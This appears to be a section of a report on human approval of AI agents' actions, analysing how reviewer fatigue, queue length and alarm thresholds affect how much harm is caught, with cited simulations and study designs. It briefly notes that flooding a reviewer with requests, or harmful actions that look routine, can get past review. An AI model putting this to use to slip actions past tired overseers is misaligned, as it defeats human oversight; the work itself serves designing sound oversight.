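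*READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a way to test agents before deployment, argues that two agents that succeed equally often may need very different amounts of review, because one gives clearer signs of when it has failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case from *READY or Not* in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one had to send 39.2% of its tasks to a person and the other 29.6%.

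In the example, cutting the queue from 1,000 to 500 leaves the share of harm caught at about 10%, and cutting it to 200 lowers the share to 9%. The share improves only below 200, where the reviewer starts to recover, so a developer who stopped at 200 would wrongly conclude that workload makes no difference.

If two people split the queue, each faces half as many requests, so the catch rate falls by 0.2 points per request instead of 0.4. Together they catch 47% of the harm by reviewing 141 actions. If both instead review the same actions, they catch at most 47% when their misses are independent, and about 40% at THERP's high level of dependence. Two reviewers who tend to miss the same things therefore catch more harm by splitting the requests than by checking each other's.

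### An alarm setting for the pair

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied an engineering version of this problem in control rooms, cockpits and automated factories, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person decides whether the danger is real. They used signal detection theory to model the person and the machine as two noisy channels that are partially correlated, meaning that some of the same noise misleads both. Designers usually set the alarm threshold to give the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, because the number of alarms affects how the person monitors. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

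In the example of 1,000 actions, a machine deciding alone should block the riskiest 161, which are those with more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If the developer keeps that threshold but has a person judge the 161 flagged actions, the person catches 26% of the harmful ones. Together, the machine and the person then stop 20% of all harm, when they could stop 32% with a shorter queue.

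Blocking all 161 actions automatically would stop 80% of the harm and be worth about 4,800 a day, compared with 3,070 for the best queue. If the system instead blocks the riskiest 120, sends the next 80 to a person and runs the rest, the daily value rises to about 5,400. These results depend on the running example's assumption that a wrong rejection loses little value, and users may not tolerate a system that blocks 119 sound actions a day to stop 0.7 harmful ones. Still, the mixed system suggests using a tired reviewer's limited attention for actions that are too doubtful to run automatically but not dangerous enough to block.

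Lowering an alarm's threshold can improve people's performance even when it causes more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. In the first experiment, a simple on-off alarm missed 10 of 46 conflicts and sounded for 10 of 34 safe aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold cut the misses to 4 but raised the false alarms to 16. Pilots became less inclined to act on the alarm, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who trust an alarm to sound when it should can give more attention to flying.

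However, more than half of the aircraft in those trials were on a collision course, so 42 of 58 alarms were real even at the lower threshold. If one action in a thousand were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 470 false alarms for each real danger. The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that fewer alarms help, but it provides little evidence about queues in which almost every request is harmless.

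### Rational skimming

The catch rate can fall without any fatigue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that checks AI drafts while other tasks wait. Let π be the chance that a draft contains an error, K the loss if the error gets through, and θ the cost of delaying everyone else by one unit of review time. Each unit of review removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, at a rate κ, so a review of length r leaves a risk of π·e^(−κr). The reviewer should continue until another moment of checking saves less than it costs, that is, until

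κ·K·π·e^(−κr) = θ

If π is below θ/(κK), even the first moment of review isn't worthwhile, and the reviewer should approve the draft without looking at it. Otherwise, the reviewer stops when the remaining risk has fallen to θ/(κK), so every reviewed draft ends up with exactly this much risk.

θ depends on how busy the team is, which depends on how long the reviews take, which depends on θ. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value that is consistent with itself. In one example with invented figures, the reviewer checks any draft with more than a 10.6% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the cut-off rises to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% risk used to get a review and now gets none.

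Applied to approval steps, the model implies that a reviewer applies a private threshold on top of the developer's official one. The developer may send 400 actions for review, but the reviewer reads only those that look worrying and approves the rest without reading them. This does little harm if the private threshold is sensible, but Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the reviewer can judge the risk at a glance, and that assumption fails when a dangerous action looks routine. They tested the model with calculations, not observations of real reviewers. Still, the model usefully implies that giving reviewers more time would restore their accuracy, whereas telling them to concentrate would not.

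### Turan's simulation

Turan put the same loop into a simulation of a coding agent's approval step. After ℓ earlier requests, the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. For each cut-off on the risk score, the simulation counts the harmful actions that run unreviewed and those the reviewer misses.

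| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Harm let through at that share | Harm let through if everything goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises and then falls as the share of actions sent for review increases, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that only a study of real people could establish it. Earlier in the paper, Turan instead assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and the penalty is then lowest when almost every action is sent for review.

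The best shares of 64% to 72% are a poor guide for real agents. In Turan's deliberately difficult set, 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous because they needed approval or should never run. An agent with one harmful action in a thousand would have a much lower best share if its risk score were reasonably accurate. One person also assigned all the labels. The majority verdict of the three role-playing models matched those labels for 74% of the actions, and the models' agreement with one another had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. If people disagreed as much, the harm let through at each threshold would depend heavily on who did the labelling.

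The order of the requests matters too. In Turan's model, an extra request can reduce the reliability only of later reviews. If the reviewer always saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would never let more harm through, and the inverted U would disappear. Agents usually propose actions in whatever order the task requires, so a developer can't sort them all. But when several requests are waiting, showing the riskiest first has no downside, and the reviewer sees them before the others cause fatigue. The argument fails if reviewers pace themselves, because someone who expects 400 requests may skim from the start.

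*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another simulation, in which each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next. The simulation compared several rules for when to ask for approval, and their ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered, which agrees with the effect of a poor risk score in the example above. Anyone who wants a harmful action approved could also exploit a reviewer's limits by adding requests.

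### Systems that learn when to ask

Machine learning researchers call the general problem "learning to defer", where a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most such systems assume the person's accuracy never changes, and few limit how many cases each person gets. Turan's simulation draws on two systems, one that models fatigue and one that limits workload.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that decides whether to classify each image itself or send it to a person. It bases each decision on the image and the number of cases it has already sent to the person in that session. It learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the person's share of the work between two limits, such as 55% and 65%. If it sends too many cases during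 training, the penalty for sending them rises. Because each case sent changes how accurate the person will be later, FALCON learns something close to the marginal rule, and may classify an easy case itself to save the person's attention for a harder one.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated people whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then fell along an S-shaped curve. They compared it with four earlier methods by averaging accuracy over every possible division of work between the person and the AI. Tracking fatigue made a bigger difference when the person tired heavily. On one set of everyday images, FALCON scored 79.6% when the person barely tired, against 78.8% for the best earlier method. When the person's accuracy dropped from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, FALCON scored 72.4%, against 67.4%.

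Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with a curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. This curve may not be typical, because the much larger English study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no fall in cancer detection over longer runs of mammograms. FALCON treats every mistake as equally bad and every case as equally tiring. A version for approval steps would need separate values for h and f, and for L and D.

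*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the cost of errors but not for reviewer fatigue. Its system, DeCCaF, assigns possibly fraudulent bank applications to a team of nine analysts and an automatic classifier. One model estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then divides each batch to minimise the expected cost of errors without giving any analyst more cases than they can handle. In the main version, a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a false alarm.

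Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was clearly better than the closest competing method in five, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts were simulated here too, and each one's accuracy stayed the same up to the caseload limit. DeCCaF can therefore divide 85 requests well among the people available, but it can't determine whether 85 is the right number. The manager still has to set that limit, which is the hardest part of the problem.

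### Estimating a reviewer's curve

To apply the marginal rule, an operator needs to know how h and f change with the length of the queue, and how much harm lies above each possible threshold. The operator can't learn either from a log of approvals. In the example of 1,000 actions, the approval share is 96.7% with a queue of 87 and 97.0% with a queue of 200. The operator might think that the reviewer has hardly changed, though the catch rate has fallen from 55% to 10%. If the catch rate had stayed at 55%, the approval share for the longer queue would have been 96.8%, because the extra actions are mostly sound. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is far too small to distinguish a tired reviewer from an alert one who receives safer requests.

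Comparing catch rates at different thresholds is misleading if the kinds of action sent for review change too. A stricter policy may send only the hardest cases, which is why *READY or Not* writes the reviewer's success rate as a function of the threshold. With harder cases, a reviewer with a short queue could have a lower catch rate than one with a long queue, even if the short queue made them more careful. An operator can isolate the effect of workload by using the same set of harmful test actions at every queue length.

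Yan's study comes close to such a comparison. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only 10, because a model had already allowed 8 that it considered safe. All seven overreaching actions stayed in the queue, so their share rose from 39% to 70%. People with the shorter queue spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 for those who saw everything. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for the full-queue group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shortening the queue seems to have made no difference to how well people caught these actions, perhaps because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. The curve may be flat at first and fall later, as Turan assumes, and an operator who tests only short queues would miss the fall.

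Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, describe a way to find the score above which an AI's answers can go out without review. They randomly assign each trial task one of several possible thresholds and have an expert judge the answers that pass. Because the assignment is random, differences in the results are not due to differences in the tasks. An operator could adapt this design to an approval step, but should assign a threshold to each reviewer for a whole day instead of to each action, because fatigue depends on everything the reviewer sees that day.

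Cho and Sun treat the expert's verdict as the truth, which an operator studying reviewer error can't do. Their method can guarantee with high confidence that no more than, say, 5% of the released answers are wrong by the expert's judgement. If the experts overlooked half the errors, the real error rate could be 10%. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, so managers can compare analysts fairly even when some usually get the hardest work. This would help in an approval step too, as long as some cases have known answers.

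To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 50%, a team needs about 93 harmful test actions at each queue length. Ten reviewers who each saw one a day would need about two working weeks per queue length. But one test a day in a queue of 87 would raise the base rate of harmful actions from 0.7% to 1.8%, and reviewers might catch more simply because harm had become more common. One test a week would raise the base rate only to 0.9%, but the team would then need more than nine weeks per queue length.

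The operator also has to audit unreviewed actions to learn how much harm the threshold lets through. With a queue of 87 in the example, only about one in 2,200 of the remaining actions is harmful, so a random audit would find very little. An audit that mostly samples actions scoring just below the threshold would find more, and the operator can weight the results to account for how often it picks each kind of action. This audit would also show whether the next action in line is dangerous enough to justify a longer queue.
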